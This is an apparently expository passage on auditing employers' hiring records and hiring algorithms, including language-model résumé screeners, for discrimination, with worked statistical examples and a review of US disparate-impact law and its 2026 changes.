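In a name-swap experiment, also called a correspondence or résumé audit, researchers invent the applicants, so they know exactly how well qualified each one is. They send employers applications that are equivalent on average and assign the names at random. A gap in replies then shows unequal treatment, without any assumption about real applicants' ability.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) describe the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, each in a different county. Every job received four pairs of applications, and in each pair one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

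Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names. Men and women had the same contact rate on average, but only because some firms favored men and others favored women. The gap between the sexes varied across firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

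The fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Using a method that limits false alarms to 5%, Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants, which together accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. They could not rule out that all 108 firms favored white names at least slightly, so the other 85 may also have discriminated.

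An average for the whole labor market is therefore weak evidence about one employer, and testing one employer is hard. If a firm receives 1,000 applications and contacts about 24% of them, the standard error of the racial gap is about 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average gap of 2.1. An employer with an average gap would have to send itself about 6,600 fictitious applications to have an even chance of detecting it. The researchers could single out 23 firms partly because they had 107 others to compare each one with.

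Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, show how the other employers help. Suppose a job gets two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white ones. If the employer ignored race, two callbacks would fall that way one time in six, which is hardly suspicious. In an earlier experiment, however, they estimate that at most 56% of the jobs with two callbacks ignored race, and 34% of those jobs called back only the white applicants. The probability that such a job ignored race is then at most

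$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.56}{0.34} \approx 0.27$$

For a later experiment, they estimate that at least 85% of such jobs discriminate.

Sending more test applications to each job reduces the risk of false accusations. In a model where 17% of employers discriminate, sending ten applications per job would detect 7% to 10% of the discriminators while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the other employers. If a regulator accused every employer with a p-value below 0.01, most of the accusations would be false. A regulator can therefore reliably identify a few heavy discriminators, but failing to detect discrimination at one job is very little evidence that the employer doesn't discriminate.

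The experiments also cover only the first reply to a written application, so they cannot test interviews. They measure how recruiters behave now, whereas the hiring record may be years old. An employer can still learn something by sending invented applications through its own pipeline without telling the recruiters, especially for jobs with many vacancies. Software is much easier to test this way. Kline and colleagues also found smaller racial gaps at firms that made their callbacks from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralized recruiting. Those firms may differ in other ways, but an employer could compare its own central and local recruiters.

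### Hiring some people the old process would reject

None of these methods shows how the rejected applicants would have performed on the job. The only direct way to find out is to hire some of them.

In the record of 300, interviewers did not rate 60 of the women as strong. If they overlook one able woman in three, 20 of those 60 could do the job, and if they are always right, none could. Suppose the employer hires 10 of the 60 at random. Even one success would be strong evidence against the interviewers, and if they do overlook able women at that rate, the chance that all 10 fail is only about 1%. The employer should also hire some of the 80 men without a strong rating, since the interviewers may overlook able men just as often. This test assumes that the employer can measure success fairly, and the employer will have to pay for the hires who fail.

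Selecting people at random for an interview, instead of a job, costs less. The model that Li and colleagues built to favor candidates with uncertain estimates is a more targeted version. It scores each applicant by

$$\text{score} = \hat{p} + 1.96\,\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted chance that the firm would hire the applicant after an interview, and $x$ is the applicant's features. $\bar{x}$ is the average features of the people already in the data, and $V$ measures how much those features have varied. The square root is an exploration bonus, which is large for applicants whose features the firm has rarely seen.

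In a simplified model that considers one feature at a time, suppose that 5 of the 1,000 people a firm has interviewed had theater degrees and 500 had economics degrees. A theater graduate gets a bonus of about 0.87 and an economics graduate about 0.06. Adding these to their predicted chances of 5% and 30% gives scores of 0.92 and 0.36, so the model selects the theater graduate. After the firm has interviewed 45 more theater graduates, their bonus falls to about 0.27. If those interviews go badly and the prediction stays at 5%, the theater graduate's score falls to 0.32 and the economics graduate ranks first. The model gives unfamiliar applicants a chance but does not keep choosing them regardless of results.

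The researchers estimate that the firm would have hired 27% of the people this model selected, a much higher share than for the recruiters' choices and a slightly lower one than for the conventional model's. They also compared the exploring model with a model of the recruiters' choices, using only applicants who were interviewed. The firm hired 17% of those whom only the exploring model ranked in the top half, and 6% of those whom only the recruiter model ranked there.

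Random assignment also made it possible to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient screener. Among them, applicants with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. By the firm's own standard, then, the recruiters had been passing over promising people from these groups.

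But nobody has run the model live, and it could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. If it would have selected 50 theater graduates and the firm had interviewed 5, it learned only from those 5. If recruiters had picked the best 5 for reasons missing from the data, the model would overestimate the rest, although the comparison of strict and lenient screeners suggests that recruiters had no such insight.

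The measure of success also depends on the firm's decisions, since an applicant counts as good if the hiring team makes an offer and the applicant accepts. A biased hiring team would therefore train the model to rate promising candidates from some groups as poor. Among the few hires with performance data, the model's scores were positively but noisily related to later ratings and promotions. To test its interviewers as well as its résumé screeners, an employer has to hire some applicants regardless of the interviewers' decisions and judge them by their work.

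## Does an audit of the data show how the model will behave?

Even after an employer has checked its ratings against outside evidence, the ratings only partly determine how a model trained on them will behave. Some auditors therefore prefer to test the finished model, since it is what will reject people and an auditor with access can run as many applications through it as they like. Others would examine the record first, because testing a model usually requires some measure of who deserved selection, and that measure tends to come from the same record. Neither audit can replace the other, since one record can produce models that behave in opposite ways.

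### How a model can be worse or better than its record

Suppose the employer with 300 applicants trains a model to predict the interviewers' "strong" rating, ranks everyone by their predicted chance of getting it, and invites the top 80, drawing lots among ties. If the model uses the test band and sex, it gives high-band men a 90% chance, high-band women 60%, low-band men 30% and low-band women 20%. High-band men fill all 80 places, so no woman is invited, although the ratings only tended to favour men.

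Suppose the record also has a column for membership of a women's professional society, and 60% of the women in each band and none of the men list a membership. The employer can delete only the column for sex, or delete both columns.

| Who chooses, and from what | Men invited | Women invited | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's own decisions | 60 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Model using test band and sex | 80 | 0 | 0 |
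| Model using test band and society | 67 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Model using test band only | 53 | 27 | 1.0 |

All three models have the same training record and the same label, so an audit of the record would give the same result for each. The impact ratio also depends on the number of places. If the employer invited everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, the model that uses sex would pick all 150 high-band applicants, and its impact ratio would be 1.

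The effect also appears in real data. In the census records that Barach used, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. He trained an ordinary logistic regression on those records, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.08. The ratio for non-white people compared with white people fell from 0.60 to 0.39. The cut-off is probably part of the reason, because about 24% of the people had high incomes but the model selected only 13%.

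A model can also score a group unfairly even when the interviewers rated it fairly. Suppose 970 of 1,000 applicants have grades on a scale where 4 is the best mark, and 30 have German grades, where 1 is the best. The interviewers know the difference and rate everyone fairly, so an audit of the ratings would find nothing wrong. But when a model is trained on all 1,000 ratings, the 30 German graduates barely affect the total error. The model therefore associates high grades with strong ratings and gives the best German graduates its lowest scores.

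The opposite can happen when interviewers are biased in different directions. If half of them mark women down by 10 points and the other half mark men down by 10, a model that does not know who interviewed whom will learn the average, which has no gap between men and women. But if all the biases run against the same group, averaging spreads the bias across everyone in that group. In the earlier example of ten interviewers, five rated 60% of the women as strong and five rated 20%. A model trained on all the ratings, with access to sex, would give every woman a 40% chance of a strong rating. A woman's chance would no longer depend on which interviewer she got, but the women who would have met the first five would be worse off.

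### Models trained on deliberately biased records

Measuring how much damage a biased record does requires knowing who the best candidate really was. Wang and colleagues, who also simulated self-censorship, invented their candidates so that they would know this.

1. Five candidates compete for each job. Each has five scores that matter for the job, five traits that recruiters might discriminate on, and five other columns that are correlated with those traits.
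2. In the fair record, the candidate with the highest average score gets the job.
3. In the discriminatory record, recruiters move every candidate below a threshold on the traits to the bottom of the list, whatever their scores. The researchers varied the threshold so that this happened to between 3% and 97% of candidates.
4. An algorithm trains on 5,000 of these recruitments, knowing only who got each job, and then picks a winner in 500 new ones. A pick is correct if the fair process would have chosen the same person.

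The researchers tested five algorithms. Four of them, including logistic regression and a small neural network, behaved similarly. In the worst cases, their accuracy fell from about 97% when trained on fair records to about 55% when trained on biased ones. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The more sophisticated methods did no better than logistic regression, although the researchers did not tune them fully.

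The fifth algorithm scores each candidate by how many of the most similar past candidates got the job. When the bias was mild, it sometimes did better after training on the biased record than on the fair one. This is weak evidence for using it, because it was the least accurate of the five on fair records, and in some of these tests the only difference was how many similar candidates it ended up using.

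The simulation measures whether the model finds the best candidate, not how large a gap it leaves between groups. Its traits also come in independent sets of five, unlike real traits. Removing the traits from the most biased records improved accuracy by around 25% when the other columns had a correlation of 0.2 with them, but made almost no difference when the correlation was 0.8. The logistic regression for the self-censorship records gave little weight to the correlated columns when it had the traits, but used those columns after the traits were removed.

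### Checking for proxies

The women's society column in the table above harms women because it carries information about sex and because interviewers rated women lower than men in the same test band. If interviewers had rated men and women in each band equally, training would have given the column no weight. A check for proxies therefore has to establish both that the columns reveal the protected trait and that the model uses that information.

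1. Take the columns that the selection model will use, remove the protected trait, and keep it aside as the thing to predict.
2. Train a simple classifier on 80% of the applicants to predict the trait from the remaining columns.
3. Measure how well it does on the other 20%. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.
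4. List the columns with the largest weights in the classifier.
5. Remove each of these columns from the selection model in turn, retrain it, and see how the impact ratio changes.

In the record of 300, the test band alone has an AUC of 0.5, and adding the society raises it to about 0.8. Removing the society from the selection model raises the impact ratio from 0.4 to 1.

The classifier may find proxies that nobody would have suspected. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models each write 1,200 German résumés, combining 30 real job-matching profiles with 40 names. They then deleted the names and personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, so that "Beraterin", a female consultant, became "Berater". A logistic regression on word frequencies could still reliably tell the résumés written for women's names from those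 written for men's. It relied on small differences in the choice of formally neutral synonyms. Turkish and German names were much harder to tell apart. Because the language models had introduced these differences, the test does not show how much applicants' own writing reveals.

A trait that is easy to predict may still have no effect on decisions. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés without names that differed only in a paragraph about community activities and interests. Nine language models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint. Yet when the same models scored the résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. The study's shortlisting test could not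 have revealed much, because many of the models shortlisted everybody.

If step 5 shows that a column matters, the employer needs evidence on whether the column predicts good work before dropping it. Salem and colleagues warn that removing correlated columns one after another can also remove highly predictive information.

### The pymetrics audit

The most detailed public audit of a hiring model before release concerns pymetrics, the vendor whose games Bommasani and colleagues later studied. For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's source code and documents in the summer of 2020, along with the full data for one client's model. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university before receiving the findings. Four of its employees are co-authors of the paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's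 methods or results.

The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories, and that the models did not use demographic data as inputs. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated data on a client's employees. The software did not stop data scientists from releasing an untested model, but the company required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second person. Some groups were missing more game data than others, but filling the gaps in other ways did not change the result.

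The test used a reference pool instead of the job's applicants. The pool typically had more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with equal proportions from each group. Suppose a model recommends 55% of white and 50% of Black players in the pool, a ratio of 0.91. If one job attracts white applicants who do unusually well at the games, the same model might recommend 75% of them and 50% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. Both ratios are correct because they are calculated from different groups of people.

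The adverse impact later found in some positions shows that passing the test before release did not guarantee a passing ratio among real applicants, but it does not show that the 2021 audit was mistaken. Pymetrics told the auditors that it retested models on the people who applied and replaced any models that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it. The later results suggest that the retests missed adverse impact in some positions, or caught it only after many people had applied.

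By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games predict job performance. These limits matter because a model can pass a test of selection rates and still be unfair. For example, a model that picked the best men and the same share of women at random would have an impact ratio of 1.

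Each model was trained on the results of 50 to 100 employees whom the client had identified as high performers. A data audit could have examined how clients chose these employees, but it would have needed their sex and race, which employers may not be willing to share, according to Wilson and colleagues. This is a practical reason to test models after training, though the tests cannot show whether clients picked the right employees.

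### Language models as screeners

An employer can also skip training and ask a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to judge résumés. These models learn from large amounts of general text, not from the employer's hiring record. An audit of that record therefore gives no information about their biases, unless the employer has trained the model further on past decisions or included some in its instructions. The usual test for bias is to send the model the same résumé twice with different names, since anyone can do this.

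The results depend heavily on the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real job adverts, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively white or Black name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most later models favored women. An employer that switches to a newer version can therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

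Results also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which also differed between the versions. With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

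The newest models look better in short, plain tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared racial groups on ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings for hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any name did. But the test used only 12 invented profiles per field and gave the models minimal instructions. When *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Keita and colleagues report that these gaps favored Black and female candidates. Telling the models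 to avoid bias did not remove the gaps, but editing their internal representations of race and sex reduced them, typically to under 1%. Those models were from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the newest ones.

A badly designed test can also produce a gap that doesn't exist. Chen and Xiao made models choose between two near-identical résumés without allowing ties, and the models mostly picked whichever came first. The impact ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39. When they allowed ties, most models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared.

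Comparing group rates can miss cases where changing an applicant's name changes the decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names, then had two of those models score the applicants. When the scoring model saw only the sentence that evaluated the applicant's fit, no group did consistently better. But at a typical cut-off, swapping the name reversed the decision in 9% to 10% of comparisons, against 3% to 6% when the model scored the résumé itself. In most of these cases, the decision was also unstable when the name stayed the same, so an employer can find many of them by running each request twice and having a person review the applicants whose results change.

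Some biases are unrelated to protected groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to human-written ones of similar quality. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Hiring records from before these tools existed could not show this bias.

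An employer that uses a language model should test it with its own instructions, adverts and output format, shuffling the order of candidates and allowing ties. It should then compute selection rates for the people who actually apply, because a test that only swaps the names on résumés leaves out any differences between the groups' real résumés.

### What to do after a failed data audit

If the audit finds that the ratings in the record of 300 probably underrate women, the employer can still build a model, but every repair has a drawback.

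The cleanest option is to change the label, for example from the interview rating to sales or error rates. The employer would then have labels only for the people it hired, at most the 80 it invited, and would have to wait months for the data.

Alternatively, new raters can score the old files without names, as in the earlier experiment. Two raters spending 15 minutes on each of 300 files would need 150 hours. With a record of 88,666 applications, like the one Li and colleagues studied, the employer could re-score only a sample, so the model would have fewer examples to learn from. Re-scoring would also leave any bias in the interview notes.

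Reweighting costs almost nothing to run. Barach lists it among the methods in open-source fairness toolkits. Each record gets a weight that makes the rating unrelated to sex:

$$w = \frac{\text{people expected in the cell if sex and rating were unrelated}}{\text{people actually in the cell}}$$

Interviewers rated 160 of the 300 applicants as strong, so if sex made no difference, about 53 of the 100 women would be rated strong. Only 40 were, so each gets a weight of 1.33. The women without a strong rating get 0.78, the strong-rated men 0.89 and the other men 1.17. With these weights, 53% of each sex counts as strong in training.

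This weighting still would not fix the model. After weighting, 87% of high-band men and 72% of high-band women count as strong, so a model that uses sex would again give all 80 places to men. The employer has to calculate the weights separately within each band, which makes the figure 80% for both sexes. Even then, reweighting cannot identify which women the interviewers overlooked, and if the interviewers were right about the women, it makes the ratings less accurate.

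Salem and colleagues suggest replacing exact scores with ranges. In their example, three candidates compete for two interviews with scores of 82, 68 and 67. Each score has an error of 3 points, so the ranges are 79 to 85, 65 to 71 and 64 to 70. The first candidate's whole range is above the other two, so that candidate gets an interview. The other two ranges overlap almost completely, so the employer draws lots for the second interview.

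If every value within a candidate's range is equally likely, the candidate who scored 67 is actually better than the one who scored 68 about 35% of the time. Drawing lots gives the lower scorer an even chance of the second interview. The person chosen this way has, on average, only half a point less ability than the higher scorer.

Ranges can also differ in width. In another of the paper's examples, a model was trained on few nonbinary candidates, so Max gets a range of 80 to 90, while Adam gets 85 to 87 and Trisha gets 92 to 95. Trisha ranks above both, but the ranges don't show whether Max is better than Adam. A single score in the middle of each range would have put Adam ahead of Max.

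Wider ranges leave more to luck. If 100 applicants have scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, an error of 3 points either way puts about 12 of them in the draw for the first place, and an error of 10 points puts in about 40. A symmetrical range corrects for random error but not for bias. If interviewers mark every woman down by 5 points, the employer has to move women's ranges up by 5, and has to get that number from outside the record. Adjusting scores by sex may also be unlawful, even when the number is right.

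## May an employer measure group differences and act on them?

Adding 5 points to every woman's score would cancel a 5-point bias against women, but it would also treat applicants differently because of their sex. That is disparate treatment under US law, and good motives do not excuse it. An employer that leaves the scores alone can also break the law, because under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful for its effects on a group, whatever the employer intended. In the record of 300 applicants, the employer followed a neutral practice of inviting only people rated strong, and it invited women at two-thirds of the men's rate.

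Title VII contains both rules. Lawyers have long disagreed about how an employer can obey both, and the US government reversed its position in 2026.

### The case for judging practices by their effects

Duke Power, the company in *Griggs*, kept its jobs segregated by race. It required a high school diploma for the better jobs, and it added a written test on the day Title VII took effect. The trial court found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both kept out Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. It held that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" against a group.

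In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made such cases harder to win by leaving workers with the burden of persuading the judge that the employer's business reason was inadequate. Congress moved that burden to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
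3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A woman from the record of 300 would point to the interview ratings, and the employer would struggle at the second step because it has no data on later performance. An employer that audited its record first would know this in time to collect the evidence or change the interview.

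Checking before deployment also protects applicants. The model that used sex and the test band gave all 80 places to men. An employer that runs the model on old applications can discover this before rejecting anyone with it, rather than after a year of turning away women, most of whom would never learn why.

Without the theory of disparate impact, many of the biases in a hiring record would have no legal remedy, because disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive. Interviewers who mistake a quiet manner for a lack of ideas may not have one, and a model trained on their ratings has no motives.

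### The case against

An employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule for the 300 applicants by giving three of the men's 60 invitations to women. The selection rates would become 28.5% for men and 23% for women, a ratio of 0.81. But three men would lose their places because they are men, and the employer would learn nothing about its interviewers. Validating the interview instead might take months, and the interview might fail.

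Critics of disparate impact object to that incentive. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination where groups have different outcomes.

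The fullest version of the argument is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued on June 9 at the request of EEOC chair Andrea Lucas. The office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by government but has never guaranteed equal results. In its view, nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so if employers must answer for effects alone, almost all of them have a reason to watch racial totals and adjust. The government may not discriminate by race or press private employers to do so. The office therefore concludes that the EEOC's approach, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional.

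It does not reject disparate impact altogether. It borrows an idea from Justice Antonin Scalia, that a gap between groups can serve as evidence to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. An employer would be liable only if the evidence made such discrimination likely. That reading changes each step of a case:

| Step | Under the Guidelines | Under the June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the gap | A gap in the whole process is enough to make the employer look for the stage responsible | The applicant must show which practice caused the gap |
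| Link to the job | The employer validates the practice, for example with a study of job performance | The employer needs only a rational business purpose, and common requirements count as job related unless shown otherwise |
| Alternatives | The employer looks for them as part of validation | The applicant must prove that one works equally well, including on cost |

The woman who sued over the interview ratings would have a good chance under the Guidelines but would probably lose under the opinion, since an interview is a rational way to choose staff. She could propose ranking people on the test band alone, which closes the gap, but without performance data she could not prove that the workers chosen this way would be equally good.

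The opinion fits awkwardly with *Griggs*. The office presumes that requirements such as aptitude tests and high school graduation are job related, and those are roughly the requirements the Supreme Court struck down in that 1971 case. The office answers that Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, whatever the trial court found. It has better support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Congress had also written a results test into the Voting Rights Act, and the Supreme Court limited that part of the law to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

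Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson defend the established doctrine in an essay summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They point out that Title VII includes the disparate-impact standard in its text and does not require racial proportionality. They also argue that the office has no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

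They are largely right on that last point. The office's main example is *Ricci*, and it acknowledges in a footnote that the city there lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas describes other companies that published their workforce figures after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and then chose people by race or sex, with some paying managers to meet diversity targets. But those companies were acting on public promises at least as much as on fear of a disparate-impact suit. The three swapped invitations show that the incentive is real, but nobody has measured how many employers act on it.

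The objection also applies to measuring group differences. Employers need not validate a procedure that has no adverse impact, but the office argues that they often have to compare groups to find out whether it does, so race enters the evaluation of nearly every practice. This is true, but the narrower theory depends on the same comparisons. To find an interviewer who marks down Black applicants, an employer has to compare that interviewer's ratings by race. The office also accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

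### What the opinion changed

Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all of them, while *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says it binds only the EEOC. Nobody claims that it binds judges. Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the statute is unchanged, applicants can still sue, and courts must still follow Supreme Court precedent. State and local laws also remain in force, including the broader disparate-impact standards of California and New York.

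The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute. One of the largest pending cases about selection models concerns age. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants aged 40 and over could jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on them.

As far as public reports show, the EEOC has not yet withdrawn the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the final step as planned for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule had appeared by early December. The EEOC's summary says that withdrawal would not affect how the other agencies apply the Guidelines. Employers would lose an accepted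 method of proving that a test is valid, but applicants could still require them to prove it.

The EEOC has acted faster on other policies. On July 6 it withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which had encouraged employers to analyze their own practices and, if they found adverse impact, to respond with goals and timetables that took account of race and sex. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency voted in October to drop its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. On December 8 it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. "Erasing data won't erase discrimination," said Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change. The separate duty to keep data on applicants does not depend on those reports.

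No court appears to have ruled on the June opinion. Legal scholars quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* see it as preparation for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains.

| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
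|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% | 1 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | 1 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. That made ten candidates, all white, eligible for the eight lieutenant posts, and nine candidates, seven white and two Hispanic, eligible for the seven captain posts. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The responsible board split 2–2, so the city did not use the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment.

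The firefighters who sued New Haven won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. The majority agreed that the pass rates were low enough to start a disparate-impact case. But it held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid such a case only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose. Besides the large gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority found no such evidence, noting that the firm that wrote the exams had studied the jobs in detail. The four dissenters thought the city had good reason to doubt that an exam with a written part worth 60% could identify good commanders.

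One proposal was to give the oral part of the exam more weight, which would have put some Black candidates in line for promotion. The majority said that changing the weights after seeing the scores might itself be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, or use different cutoffs, on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

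### Changing the process before anyone is assessed

Salem and colleagues base their procedure on what the Court left open. The majority objected to throwing out results after people had studied for an exam and relied on its rules. It also wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity. New Haven's consultants had deliberately interviewed extra minority firefighters while preparing the exams, without objection from the majority. Salem and colleagues conclude that an employer may study its old data for bias and design a better process if it does so before assessing the next applicants, when nobody has yet earned a place that the change could take away.

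A critic can reply that the timing does not matter if the motive is the same. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even neutral changes are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group "balanced down". On that view, an employer that tests ten models on old applications and picks the one with the best impact ratio has made a race-based decision, even before it evaluates any new applicants.

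The Supreme Court may soon decide how much of this objection the law supports. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, over four selective schools. After the district began considering the poverty of applicants' previous schools, the share of Asian American pupils admitted fell, and the parents say the district intended this. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were still not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether the parents must show disproportionate harm.

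The same question could arise from the 300 applicants. Suppose the employer replaces its interviews with the model that uses the test band alone, which selects men and women at almost the same rate. The men would have no complaint based on selection rates, but they would get seven fewer places than under the old process. If the employer made the change to help women, the men could argue that they lost those places because of their sex. The school district is a public body bound by the Constitution, so a ruling would not settle the matter for private employers. It could still affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

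Salem and colleagues have the better reading of *Ricci*, but their claim is safest when the change has a reason that would hold even if it helped no group. Applied to the repairs that an employer might make after a failed audit, this gives very different levels of risk:

| Repair | Uses the sex of the person being scored? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| New raters re-score every file without names | No | Low, because the aim is accuracy and everyone gets the same treatment |
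| Drop the column for a women's professional society | No | Low if the column does not predict good work, higher if the only reason is the impact ratio |
| Weight the training records by sex | Only in training | Unsettled |
| Add 5 points to women's scores | Yes | High, and the 1991 Act forbids it outright for test scores |

The score ranges that Salem and colleagues recommend belong in the first row if every range is calculated the same way, and in the last row if the employer shifts them for one sex. Evidence from outside the record makes the first two repairs easier to defend, since an employer that can show its interviewers misjudged people is correcting a mistake. Timing also matters, because an employer that changes its model during a hiring round, after ranking the applicants, is close to New Haven's position.

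### Rules that require or reward an audit

While federal agencies retreat, some other governments have made audits compulsory or useful. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that replaces or substantially assists a hiring decision. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

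The city's rules allow the auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. A first-time buyer can comply with figures that include none of its applicants or jobs. In some pymetrics positions, adverse impact did not show up in pooled figures of this kind. The law also covers only what the tool does, so an employer can comply without examining the past decisions the tool learned from.

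Enforcement has been light. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's consumer protection department had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Bias audits are optional in California but can help an employer defend against a discrimination claim. Under regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025, a court hearing a claim about automated hiring may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that did not test has a weaker defense, and one that tested but did not act on the results may be in a worse position. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, including data used to build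 or customize a system for them, such as hiring records used to train their own model.

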